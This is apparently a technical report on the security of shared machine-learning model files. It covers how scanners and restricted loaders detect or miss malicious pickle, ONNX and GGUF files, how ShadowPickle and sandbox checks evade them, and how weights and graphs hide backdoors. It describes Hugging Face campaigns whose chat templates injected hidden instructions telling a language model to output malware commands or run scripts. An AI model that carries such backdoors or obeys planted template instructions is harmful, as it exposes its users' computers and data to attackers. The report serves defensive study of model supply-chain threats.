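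This takes more work than reading a list of names, because the scanner has to load the whole model and run code that may be malicious. It is still feasible on a fairly large scale. According to Pradhan and colleagues, ModelTracer's developers ran it on 12,793 models and found 14 malicious ones.

A sandbox reveals only what happens during the test. Malicious code can check for signs that it is in a virtual machine (a simulated computer, which scanners often use) and do nothing if it finds them. Pradhan and colleagues built a model that ModelTracer detected until they added such a check. Delaying the malicious action did not prevent detection in their examples. A backdoor in the graph or the weights does not activate during the test, because ModelTracer loads the model but never gives it an input.

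ModelTracer also uses a forbidden list, but its list contains system calls instead of Python functions. The list leaves out the calls that read and write files, so ModelTracer misses code that reads a private file and prints the contents. Adding those calls would cause false alarms, since every model has to read files while it loads.

### Rules made for each library

PickleBall, the loader that permits only what a given library's models need, starts from the model class the user specifies. It reads the definition of that class in the library's source code and records the types of object its attributes can hold. It then does the same for each of those types until it finds no new ones.

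PickleBall produces two lists, one of names that the file may import and a much shorter one of functions that it may call. For the flair library, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries. If a file imports something that isn't on the first list, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and continues loading, stopping with an error only if the dummy is later used. A harmless model that contains leftover records from training can therefore still load.

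Generating the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library, and a user needs to repeat this only when the library changes. However, the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand because their analysis tool couldn't read some newer features of Python.

Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with three other tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models:

| Tool | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
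|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loading | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

Both scanners missed some malicious models. Both restricted loaders blocked every malicious model, but also many harmless ones. Of the nine malicious models ModelScan missed, five called functions that weren't on its list. Three fetched harmful content during loading, which a scanner can't detect by reading the original file. The last contained a harmful program after the point where ModelScan stopped reading, although ordinary loading wouldn't have reached it either.

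These rates depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. Scanning projects had already found 82 of the 84 malicious models on Hugging Face, so the sample contains few attacks designed to evade scanners. The harmless models came from 16 libraries, and all 95 that the weights-only setting blocked came from four: flair, PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO. PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95. Most of its failures were YOLO models, which refer to the same class by different names in different places.

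### ShadowPickle and replaced modules

Pradhan and colleagues tested three attacks in which the harmful function is not in the model file or in a library that the victim already has. The victim has to obtain it separately:

| Attack | What the victim must install or download | Must the victim turn off weights-only loading? |
|---|---|---|
| Public package | An existing Python package that can run commands | Yes |
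| Accompanying file | A Python file published with the model | Yes |
| Replaced module | The attacker's package, which replaces a standard part of Python with an altered copy | No |

The researchers inserted each attack into 1,000 popular models from Hugging Face and ran five freely available tools on the modified models. They also tested 3,000 harmless models. The table shows how many models each tool flagged or blocked.

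| Tool | Harmless models (3,000) | Public package (1,000) | Accompanying file (1,000) | Replaced module (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 2,834 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Weights-only loading | 54 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 |
| ModelTracer | 0 | 907 | 953 | 821 |

The paper's headline figure is a 63% evasion rate for the replaced module, averaged over the five tools, which missed 3,140 of 5,000 tests in total. No model escaped all five tools, because Fickling flagged every one, but Fickling also flags 94% of harmless models, so its warnings are of little use. ModelTracer detected 82% of the models with no false alarms.

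ModelTracer did much better on the ShadowPickle test models than in the comparison by Kellas and colleagues, where it missed nearly half of the malicious models. This is probably because many of the ShadowPickle models ran system commands or opened connections, which ModelTracer monitors.

The abstract's claim that ShadowPickle evades ten scanners and four model hubs needs qualifying. Five of the ten scanners were the ones on Hugging Face, which the researchers tested by uploading a few examples. Hugging Face's PickleScan flagged the public-package and accompanying-file attacks, but none of the five flagged the basic version of the replaced-module attack. Hugging Face was also the only hub that scanned the uploads. OpenCSG's scanner didn't examine the files, and GitHub and ModelScope have no scanner for models.

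Disguising the harmful code made it easier to detect, because the disguised versions needed an extra library for hiding code, which both ClamAV and Hugging Face's PickleScan flagged as suspicious.

### Whether ShadowPickle was the first to defeat weights-only loading

The replaced module gets past weights-only loading because PyTorch checks the names of components but not their code. The model refers to a standard Python component on PyTorch's permitted list, and the computer loads the attacker's version instead. PyTorch rejected 39 of the 1,000 models, but only because of how those files happened to be arranged, and it rejected none after the researchers adjusted the attack.

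Pradhan and colleagues say that, as far as they know, no earlier attack had evaded the protection of `weights_only=True`. CVE-2025-32434 contradicts that if "evade" means running code despite the setting, and exploiting it didn't require the victim to install a package.

The claim is more plausible if read more narrowly. The 2025 flaw bypassed the restricted loader by passing the file to a different one, whereas ShadowPickle goes through the restricted loader using a permitted name. ShadowPickle also worked on PyTorch 2.9.1, which included the fix for the 2025 flaw.

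But ShadowPickle requires much more from the victim. Someone who installs the attacker's package has already put malicious code on their computer, and other programs that use the altered component could run it without any model file. The attack is therefore as much a problem with Python packages as with models. Instructions to install packages are fairly unusual for popular language models. The 3,000 most liked repositories for text generation had only 31 requirements files, which list the packages to install.

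Pradhan and colleagues propose checking whether standard Python components come from Python's installation folder. With this check, weights-only loading rejected all 3,000 malicious models and still blocked only 54 harmless ones. They also added PyTorch's permitted names to Fickling's list, which reduced false alarms from 2,834 to 2,374. Fickling then missed every replaced module until they added the same folder check.

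### False alarms at the scale of a hub

When malicious models are rare, even a fairly low rate of false alarms can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose a hub has a million pickle models and 100 of them are malicious. At the rates that Kellas and colleagues measured, ModelScan would catch about 89 of the 100 but also flag about 63,500 harmless models, or roughly 700 for every malicious model it caught.

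The true number might be much lower, since those rates come from a small sample of unusual libraries. ModelScan flagged none of the 3,000 harmless models in the ShadowPickle study, but the researchers had picked these from models that Hugging Face's scanners hadn't flagged. PickleScan and ModelScan are open versions of two of those scanners, so their perfect scores were almost guaranteed.

False alarms also weaken scanners that leave the decision to users. Liu and colleagues warn that people who see many false warnings stop reading them. Reading the warnings carefully may not help much, because some of the dangerous functions the team found have innocent-sounding names.

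### Clean code around a tampered model

A pickle scanner checks the instructions that rebuild the tensors, not how the numbers in them affect the model's behavior. In the earlier loan example, the weight-level attacker changed six numbers and imported nothing new, so the scanner would find the same imported names as in the untampered model. In safetensors format, the file would have no imports to check. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude tampered weights from what PickleBall is meant to stop.

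Code scanners miss graph-level backdoors for a similar reason. The comparison and multiplication in the loan example are standard operators that clean models also use. Scanning for dangerous operators helps only when the operator itself can do harm, as with the TensorFlow file operators that Zhu and colleagues used. ModelScan failed to detect even those.

Chat templates need a separate check, because the harmful part may be an ordinary English sentence. Düzgün describes GGUF Radar, a tool for detecting tampered GGUF files and rebuilding clean ones. In the main campaign Düzgün found, the attacker first published files with hidden malware and altered the chat template later, so an earlier scan of the template would have found nothing wrong.

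### Looking for suspicious shapes in a graph

Protect AI's scanner has a rule, PAIT-ONNX-200, for graph-level backdoors in ONNX files. Palo Alto Networks now publishes the rule. According to Protect AI, such a backdoor is typically a parallel path from the model's input to its output.

A rule like this reads the graph without running the model, so it should take little compute. Many legitimate image classifiers, including ResNet, also have parallel paths that carry data around some of their layers, so the rule has to distinguish these from malicious ones by details such as where the path starts and which operators are on it. Protect AI publishes no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so nobody outside the company can tell how well the rule does this.

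The rule could also miss backdoors that have no long side branch. Some of those designed by Langford and colleagues instead send their signal through the model's own layers. The Batch Isolation Checker doesn't solve this problem, because it checks only for leaks between users.

Protect AI advises users who receive a warning to draw the graph with Netron or contact the model's creator. Contacting the creator doesn't help if the creator is the attacker, and drawing the graph helps mainly with small models. In Langford's study, people who read model code often missed backdoors even when they knew to look for them.

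### Searching for a trigger

To detect a backdoor in the weights, a tester has to study how the model behaves. In the loan example, the tester can easily do this by keeping b at 20 and increasing a by one at a time. The score should rise by 2 with each step, but it goes from −7.5 at a = 6 to 94.5 at a = 7, then back to −3.5 at a = 8. The tester can spot this anomaly without knowing the trigger in advance.

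An image has far too many possible values to try them all, so detectors search more cleverly. Neural Cleanse, one of the detectors that Chen and colleagues tested, looks for the smallest patch that would make a model assign many different images to the same class. For each class t, it adjusts a pattern Δ and a mask m to minimise

loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ·|m|

The mask determines how much of each pixel the pattern replaces in the image x. The first term is small when the model f assigns the altered image to class t. The second term penalises large masks, and λ sets how heavily. Most classes need a large mask, so if one class needs only a tiny mask, the tester may have found a backdoor's trigger.

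The method needs sample images, access to the model's gradients and a separate search for every class. A positive result is only grounds for suspicion, because a clean model may also have a class that is unusually easy to reach.

A search of this kind can sometimes find a backdoor in the graph too, since it tests the whole model's behavior. But it depends on improving the pattern in small steps. In the weight-level version of the loan model, the added score is already 50 at a = 6.5, which helps guide the search toward 7. In the graph-level version, the comparison adds nothing until a is exactly 7, so the added score can't guide the search.

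Language models are harder still to check because their input consists of separate tokens, which a search can't adjust by small amounts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, and testing a million a second would take about 32 years. The tester also has to recognise the harmful behaviour, which could be anything from a refusal to a subtle error in a program, whereas an image classifier has a fixed list of classes to check.

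The attack in *MetaBackdoor* responds to the length of the input, so a search for suspicious words would miss it. Chen and colleagues' models have no working backdoor to find until somebody compiles them. A tester who sends text to a model without using its chat template would miss an attack in the template. Kaneko's method of learning to recognise a poisoned trigger doesn't replace a search for triggers, because it first needs inputs that activate the backdoor.

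### Which tools cover which kind of tampering

In the table, "checks" means that a tool covers that kind of tampering in every format it accepts, though attackers may still evade it. "Partly" means that the tool looks only for certain patterns or behaviour.

| Tool | Weights | Graph | Loading step | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan and Fickling | does not check | does not check | partly | does not check |
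| ModelScan | does not check | partly | partly | does not check |
| ModelTracer | does not check | does not check | partly | does not check |
| Weights-only loading and PickleBall | does not check | does not check | checks | does not check |
| Antivirus engines | does not check | does not check | partly | partly |
| Protect AI's graph rule | does not check | partly | does not check | does not check |
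| Trigger searches such as Neural Cleanse | partly | partly | does not check | does not check |
| GGUF Radar | does not check | does not check | does not check | partly |

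## How model hubs spread tampered models

Most people who download models from strangers use a model hub, and Hugging Face is by far the largest. In July 2024 it had 752,269 models, about 18 times as many as the next largest of the 15 hubs compared in *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024). By late November 2026 it had 3,273,389 public model repositories, according to Düzgün.

Anyone with an account can add a repository to a model hub, and an organised group can add thousands. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* covers a campaign that JFrog uncovered in late November 2026. The attackers used 175 accounts to publish 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (pages for demonstrating models), all on the same day. They also set up 201 model repositories, some empty. The Spaces advertised game cheats and led visitors to malware on other sites,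 so the attackers didn't need to tamper with a model.

Most of the accounts were created the previous year, so an account's age is poor evidence that it is genuine. Hugging Face disabled the Spaces after JFrog reported them. JFrog's researchers think the attackers expect each batch to last only a couple of days and prepare the next one in advance.

### Borrowed names and inflated popularity

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). By 7 May, a repository unconnected to OpenAI, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, was among the top trending models on Hugging Face.

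According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word. The copy linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader. On Windows, it also fetched a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, this step failed without an error message.

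This attack would have worked even alongside a clean safetensors file, because it didn't depend on the weights, a graph or a chat template. The script got its instructions from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change what it installed without changing anything on Hugging Face.

The repository gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both figures almost certainly inflated. The evidence is stronger for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. HiddenLayer published no similar breakdown of the downloads.

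The number of infected computers must be lower than the download count if that count was inflated, and a download infected a computer only if the user then ran the script on Windows. Some news coverage treated the two numbers as the same. Fadilpašić, in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, wrote that the malware had reached more than 240,000 computers. Hugging Face removed the repository and told HiddenLayer that it had broken the site's terms of service. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical script, uploaded under another account about two weeks earlier. Their names referred to well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

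An attacker may be able to take over a trusted name instead of imitating it. Zhao and colleagues describe "AI Jacking", in which someone registers a model or dataset name that a respected organisation has abandoned. If a laboratory changes its account name and a stranger registers the old one, programs that still request models under the old name will download the stranger's files. Specifying a commit hash prevents this, because the download fails unless the stranger has copied the original history, in which case the program gets the original files.

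A commit hash also helps if someone steals a publisher's access token, which works like a password for programs. With the token, an attacker can upload files to the publisher's real account, where users see the right name, history and popularity figures. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which Lasso Security found more than 1,500 exposed Hugging Face tokens, some of which put users of Meta's Llama models at risk.

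### A model that passes through several hands

One of the malicious models that Düzgün found was `Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF`. Judging by its name, several people had worked on it. Qwen is Alibaba's model family. "Abliterated" commonly describes a model whose weights someone has edited so that it stops refusing requests, and people associate the name Huihui with such models. Somebody then converted the result to GGUF, and an account called Mir2k published it.

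People often have to rely on strangers for a model like this, because the original developer may not offer a version without refusals or one small enough for a laptop. The table shows each step of such a chain for a typical language model. The last two rows are alternatives, since a user normally needs only one of the two formats.

| Step | Weights | Graph | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes safetensors files | Fixed by training | Comes from the user's library | In a separate file |
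| A stranger fine-tunes or edits the model | Change legitimately, so a backdoor could be among the changes | Still comes from the library | The stranger can edit it |
| A second stranger quantises it and converts it to GGUF | All rounded, which could activate a dormant backdoor | Comes from the runtime | Copied into the file, where the converter can edit it |
| Or a second stranger exports it to ONNX | May be rounded | Written into the file, where the exporter can add operators | Usually in a separate file |

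Each step makes it harder to compare the model with a trusted copy. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so their hash no longer matches the developer's even if nobody tampered with them. Quantisation changes them again. The template is easier to check because it is text that a reader can compare with the original. The ONNX graph has no published original to compare it with, since the safetensors files never contained a graph.

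Honest people can also spread a tampered model. If a popular fine-tuned model has a backdoor in its weights and ten reputable users each publish eight quantised versions of it, 80 more files may contain the backdoor, and removing the original won't remove them.

A fairly small group does much of this conversion. Splunk counted roughly 219,000 GGUF files from just over 2,500 accounts, an average of nearly 90 each. It mentions one team, mradermacher, that is well known for converting models on a large scale. An attacker who took over such an account could reach users of many different models at once.

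Automatic conversion services create a similar risk. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Wickens and Schulz of HiddenLayer on hijacking the conversion of models to safetensors on Hugging Face. To convert a pickle file to safetensors, a service must first load it. Unless the loader is restricted, a malicious file can run code on the service's machine, and that code might then interfere with other people's models. The converted files would still be valid safetensors and safe to open, but they would contain weights the attacker had chosen. A service can limit this danger by using a restricted loader and isolating each conversion.

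The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that users also have to trust the hub's own systems, because an intruder with enough access could replace a model without using its publisher's account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* mentions no altered model files in its account of the break-in, but it does not confirm that every file was intact.

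### Malware first, instructions later

A publisher can replace the files in a repository at any time, and software that doesn't specify a version normally fetches the newest one. A model that was clean when one person reviewed it may therefore be malicious when another downloads it. The publisher can also restore the old files afterwards.

The Mir2k account took advantage of this in two stages. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the account created 14 repositories, 12 of which were empty and named after models that people expected soon. The other two held "uncensored" language models in GGUF format. Each file had a Windows program hidden after the last tensor, in a part of the file that runtimes don't read, but the chat templates were clean. Anyone who tested the models or read their templates at this stage would have found nothing wrong.

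On 26 November 2026, the attacker replaced both templates. The new ones contained an instruction to start every answer with a command. If the user ran the command, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. The attacker replaced the templates again the same day, because the first version worked only if the user had saved the model in a particular folder. The hidden program could steal passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

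Accounts differ on when the campaign began. ThreatRoundup dates the repositories to 22 November, while HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a Japanese news digest, reports that the two models appeared on 14 and 16 November. By either account, people could download the models for several days before the templates changed.

That delay helped the attacker build up a download count and get past early reviews, but it also limited the attack's reach, because a downloaded GGUF file doesn't update itself. People who downloaded a model before 26 November had the malware but not the instruction to run it, unless they downloaded the file again. Düzgün knew of no earlier public report of an attack that combined a program stored after the last tensor with a template activated later.

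The other three malicious models came from an account called timdedid and contained no hidden program. When a message contained "What is", a phrase most users would type sooner or later, their template inserted a false system instruction telling the model to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the user had given the model a tool for running commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has established what it would have done.

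### What the November 2026 scan could find

The scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, but it looked for only a few kinds of tampering. According to ThreatRoundup, it analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. GGUF Radar, the tool that Düzgün released with the results, also checks for bytes after the last tensor. These checks wouldn't detect a backdoor in the weights, extra operators in an ONNX graph or harmful code in a pickle file. The count of five malicious models therefore includes only GGUF files that had suspicious templates or hidden data and were still online.

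Independent confirmation is limited. Most of the press coverage repeats Düzgün's analysis, though other researchers can check the findings using the file hashes and detection rules Düzgün published. 黃 reported in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November after being told about them. This suggests that Hugging Face took the report seriously, though the article quotes no statement from the company. ThreatRoundup also lists a copy of one timdedid model on Ollama, another model-sharing site, and removal from Hugging Face wouldn't affect that copy.

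The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November: 1,946 for the two from Mir2k and 482 for the three from timdedid. The total had risen to 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed them, according to 黃. The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 "victims", but Düzgün correctly explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and one person may have downloaded a model several times.

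Most of these downloads probably did no harm. Many of the Mir2k downloads may have happened before the templates changed. Even after that, chatting with the model was safe unless the user ran the command. The timdedid models could do harm only if the user had connected them to a tool for running commands. Nobody has published a count of infected computers, so the number of victims could range from zero to a large share of the people who downloaded the models.

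### How many malicious models researchers have found

Zhao and colleagues built a scanner called MalHug to search Hugging Face for harmful code, and ran it for over three months on a copy of the site at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They found 91 malicious models, published between March 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 76 used pickle or a related format, and 15 were Keras models with malicious Lambda layers. They also found nine malicious scripts for loading datasets.

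Zhao and colleagues collected information about 760,999 models for MalHug, but excluded those with restricted access and analysed 705,991. Of these repositories, 133,058 contained no model files, which left about 573,000 to scan. Roughly one in 6,300 of those was malicious. Later papers don't always report the number scanned correctly; Pradhan and colleagues, for example, put it at 760,000.

MalHug extracts the code from a model file without running it, then traces how data moves through that code. For example, it raises an alarm if information about the user's computer could reach a function that sends data over the internet. Comparing imports with a list is not enough on its own, because many suspicious functions have ordinary uses. One such function, `getattr`, appeared 3,775 times in the model files, and the researchers found no malicious use of it. People reviewed the results by hand.

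Some of the 91 models were proofs of concept by researchers and did no direct harm, but these are hard to tell apart from malicious models. An account called star23 published ten models labelled "for research use", with warnings not to download them. Loading one still connected the user's computer to an outside server that could control it. One of the models was named `baller10`, which resembles `baller423`, the name of an account that JFrog had already linked to a malicious model.

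In February 2025, ReversingLabs, a security company, found two more malicious models, one of them with a similar name, `ballr7`. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that they had apparently gone unnoticed for more than eight months. Hugging Face's PickleScan had missed the harmful code because the attacker had deliberately broken the pickle files at a point after that code. However, the attacker had also compressed the models in a format that PyTorch's normal loading function can't open, so a user would have had to unpack them first. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a new method than a serious attack. Hugging Face removed them and improved PickleScan.

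Splunk searched for malicious chat templates in January 2026 and found none, but it probably didn't see every template. It collected about 50 distinct templates, whereas Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130. Splunk also read only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, so it couldn't have found a program hidden at the end.

*Canary*, a 2026 audit of 185,000 GGUF models, found 24 dangerous templates. Twenty were written to run code on the user's computer by exploiting a vulnerable loader, and the other four contained hidden instructions for the model. The clearest example contained instructions to insert a link and not to mention the instruction, but the repository's name, `test-qwen2.5-7B`, suggests an experiment. The audit's web page labels all 24 templates malicious and claims no false positives, but it also states that the findings are signs of risk, not proof that a model is malicious.

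| Search | What it covered | What it looked for | Malicious models or templates reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 models | Harmful code in pickle and Keras files | 91, including proofs of concept |
| ModelTracer's developers | 12,793 models | Suspicious behaviour during loading | 14 |
| Splunk | About 156,000 GGUF models | Unusual chat templates | 0 |
| *Canary* | 185,000 GGUF models | Dangerous chat templates | 24, probably including tests |
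| Düzgün | 3,273,389 repositories | Harmful templates and hidden data in GGUF files | 5 |

These numbers can't be added together or combined into a single rate, because the searches looked for different things at different times. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of more than four million models. That is about 1%, or roughly a hundred times the rate that Zhao and colleagues found across all the repositories they analysed. The rates probably differ mainly because Protect AI counts anything its scanner flags as suspicious, while Zhao's team reviewed suspicious code to see what it did.

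### Whether any of these models had a graph-level backdoor

None of the confirmed malicious models described here had a graph-level backdoor. The attackers used code that ran during loading, scripts beside the model, or chat templates. This is only weak evidence that graph-level backdoors are rare on hubs, because none of the five searches in the table was designed to find one.

Zhao and colleagues classed ONNX as secure because an ONNX file can't contain arbitrary code, and they did not search ONNX graphs for backdoors. They flagged 35 TensorFlow models with operators that can read or write files, but did not examine them further, reasoning that such operators can't run system commands directly. Zhu and colleagues have since shown that an attacker can get around this limit with a model that writes a Python file, which another program later runs. It is still unknown whether any of the 35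 models were malicious.

The 15 Keras models come closest to a graph-level attack, because a Lambda layer is part of the model's calculation. But Zhao and colleagues classify the malicious behaviour they found mainly as remote control, information theft and proofs of concept. These harm the user's computer without needing to change the model's answers.

Küchler and colleagues examined graphs from Hugging Face, but only for leaks between users, and did not reach a verdict on most of the files. Protect AI has flagged suspicious ONNX graphs but has not publicly shown that any of them contains a working backdoor.

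Attackers may also have little reason to use the graph. They can sell stolen passwords or empty a cryptocurrency wallet immediately, whoever the victim is. A backdoor that makes a chatbot answer harmful questions is valuable only to someone who can send it the trigger. Backdoors that redirect tool calls could be more profitable, but they take more skill to build than a script. File formats also matter. In July 2024, more than 55% of the models Zhao and colleagues counted used pickle-based formats, compared with about 2.5% for TensorFlow.

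Malware is also easier to discover after it runs. It starts programs, contacts servers and leaves files on the disk, so antivirus software or a company's network monitoring may detect it even if the hub's scanners did not. A graph-level backdoor that only changes the model's answers leaves no such traces. The user would see an occasional wrong answer, which ordinary models also give.

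## Signatures, graph comparison and isolation

Scanners find only the kinds of tampering their developers thought to look for, but other defences work without recognising an attack. A signature confirms who published a set of files and that nobody has changed them since. Comparing a model with a trusted copy can reveal a change whatever the attacker's purpose. Isolation keeps a malicious file away from anything valuable on the user's computer.

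### How signing works

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common choice, changing a single bit produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. But the user has to get the correct fingerprint from somewhere the attacker can't change it. If the model page lists it beside the file, someone who takes over the publisher's account can replace both.

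A digital signature avoids this problem. The publisher signs the fingerprint with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who steals the account without the key can upload a different file but can't sign it in the publisher's name.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The publisher lists the hash of every file in the bundle and signs the whole list with a single signature. The files can include weights, settings, tokenisers (which split text into tokens) and datasets. The signature is in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

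Publishers can sign models with a company certificate, an ordinary key or Sigstore, an open-source signing service. With Sigstore, they don't need to guard a key for years. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the publisher proves their identity through an existing login and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where a company can notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name.

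A valid signature guarantees only that a particular signer approved these exact files, not that the model is clean. The publisher may have planted a backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. The attacker behind the Mir2k account could have signed every malicious file with a valid signature. Users therefore have to check who signed as well as whether the signature is valid. For older versions of its Granite models, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to confirm that the signature belongs to a specific IBM email address.

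### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and claims that this made NGC the first major hub to offer signed models. IBM signs its Granite language models but still calls signing an experimental feature.

Signing was very rare on Hugging Face a few years ago. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%). A signed commit authenticates a change to a repository, which isn't quite the same as signing a model. The signatures were also difficult to check independently. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own verification results.

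A signature protects only people who check it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) says that publishers have begun to sign models, but that enforcing the check at download is still manual. It describes an add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many servers. The add-on verifies a model's signature before the program that uses the model starts.

Every fine-tuned, quantised or converted version of a model also needs a new signature, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out. If a third party converts a signed model to ONNX, the developer's signature doesn't cover the new file.

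### Why hashing the tensors is not enough

A hash of the tensors leaves out the graph's operations, as the small graph from the first section shows. That graph multiplies the input by W, adds b and applies ReLU. Its six weights, in order, are 1, −2, 3, 1, 1 and 1.

A toy fingerprint for the tensors could multiply each weight by its position in the list and add the results: 1 − 4 + 9 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21. A toy fingerprint for the graph could count the letters in its operators' names, which total 13 for MatMul, Add and ReLU.

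| Version | Output for the input (2, 1) | Tensor fingerprint | Graph fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (6, 0) | 21 | 13 |
| The weight 3 changed to −3 | (0, 0) | 3 | 13 |
| ReLU deleted | (6, −2) | 21 | 9 |

SHA-256 is far harder to defeat than this toy, but it would not detect the deleted operator either if the user hashed only the tensors. The optional checksum in an ONNX file has the same limitation because it covers only tensors stored in a separate file.

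A useful graph hash has to include the connections, attributes and constants as well as the operators. Hashing every file in the folder is simpler and also covers chat templates. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack on systems that signed only some files, such as the weights. The attack changed templates and other unsigned files. Signing and checking the whole bundle would have prevented it, but according to the paper, few open model hubs do this.

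### Comparing a converted graph with a trusted one

To check a stranger's ONNX conversion, a user can export the same model from the developer's source code and compare the two graphs. If they match, the stranger added no operators. This depends on the source code and the exporter being clean. If both people used the same malicious exporter, the graphs would match and both would contain the backdoor.

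Untampered exports of the same model often differ. One may use merged operators such as `Gemm` where another uses separate ones. An optimiser may also calculate fixed parts of the graph in advance and replace several operators with one constant. The order of the nodes can vary too, because independent branches can be listed in either order.

Software can remove the superficial differences by renaming the nodes in a standard way and sorting them, and by running the same optimiser on both graphs before comparing them. A reviewer then has to explain any differences that remain. Küchler and colleagues' data-stealing backdoor added 19 operators to a graph of more than 4,000. Those 19 would stand out if the graphs were otherwise identical, but if legitimate optimisation had changed another 600, the reviewer would have to find them among 619 changes.

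Comparing the models' outputs would not reveal a dormant backdoor, and legitimate optimisation can change outputs too. Schulz and colleagues cite tests by Louloudakis and Rajan in which nearly 30% of image classifiers changed in accuracy after optimisation. Schulz and colleagues call for tools that could prove the graphs before and after export are equivalent, but leave this for future work.

### A public registry of graph hashes

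Schulz and colleagues also propose a public registry of hashes for graphs from trusted releases, such as those by Meta and Microsoft. A company could check its own copy against the registry, then compare the graph with a stored baseline each time it redeploys the model.

One registry entry could cover thousands of fine-tuned versions of a model, because fine-tuning normally leaves the graph unchanged. This works only if the hash leaves out the learned weights, including any that the exporter stored as node attributes. The hash must still include the other constants, because an attacker could hide part of a backdoor in them.

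Variation between exports is a bigger obstacle. Five exporter versions, three optimisation levels and four precision levels could give one model 60 legitimate graphs. Schulz and colleagues want any change in operator order to invalidate the signature, which would also reject harmless reordering unless everyone first sorted the nodes the same way. A graph's absence from the registry would therefore be weak evidence of tampering. Someone would also have to decide which graphs to trust, because registering a backdoored graph would make it look safe.

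### What reproducible conversion needs

Comparison would be much easier if repeating a conversion always produced exactly the same bytes. Software developers have largely achieved this for ordinary programs. Over 96% of packages for a recent version of Debian could be rebuilt exactly in continuous tests. Liu and Tsai (2026) report this figure in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* and investigate whether the same is possible for quantised GGUF models.

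In a survey of 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, none recorded enough about the software environment for another person to repeat the quantisation with confidence. Only 19 model cards named the llama.cpp release the publisher had used, and GGUF has no standard field for it.

It may be possible to reproduce the files. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four repositories by one publisher, and succeeded with one using only the published information. After they supplied two missing details, seven matched the originals exactly on an x86 processor (the type in most PCs) and five on an Arm processor.

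One missing detail was the precision of each tensor. Publishers use labels such as "Q4_K_M", but two files with that label can store the same tensor at different precisions. The other missing detail was whether the compiler had fused multiplication and addition into one step, which changes the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. In separate steps, the product 1.0201 rounds to 1.02, and the answer is 0. A fused step rounds only at the end, so the answer is 0.0001. Small differences like this can change how the quantiser scales a block of weights.

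Many quantisers also use an importance matrix, a record of which weights matter most when the model processes sample text. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text, but none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. Using their version changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Others may be unable to recreate the original matrix, so the publisher has to share it.

In one test, turning off fused arithmetic made the results identical on both processors for all four quantisation types. It had no measurable effect on the model's quality, but it wasn't the default in llama.cpp as of September 2026.

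Accepting approximate matches would let an attacker make small changes undetected. Liu and Tsai estimate that someone could change up to about 0.2% of one model's weights, or roughly two million, without exceeding the differences between honest conversions. A more targeted attack changed the stored values for a single token by tiny amounts. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change.

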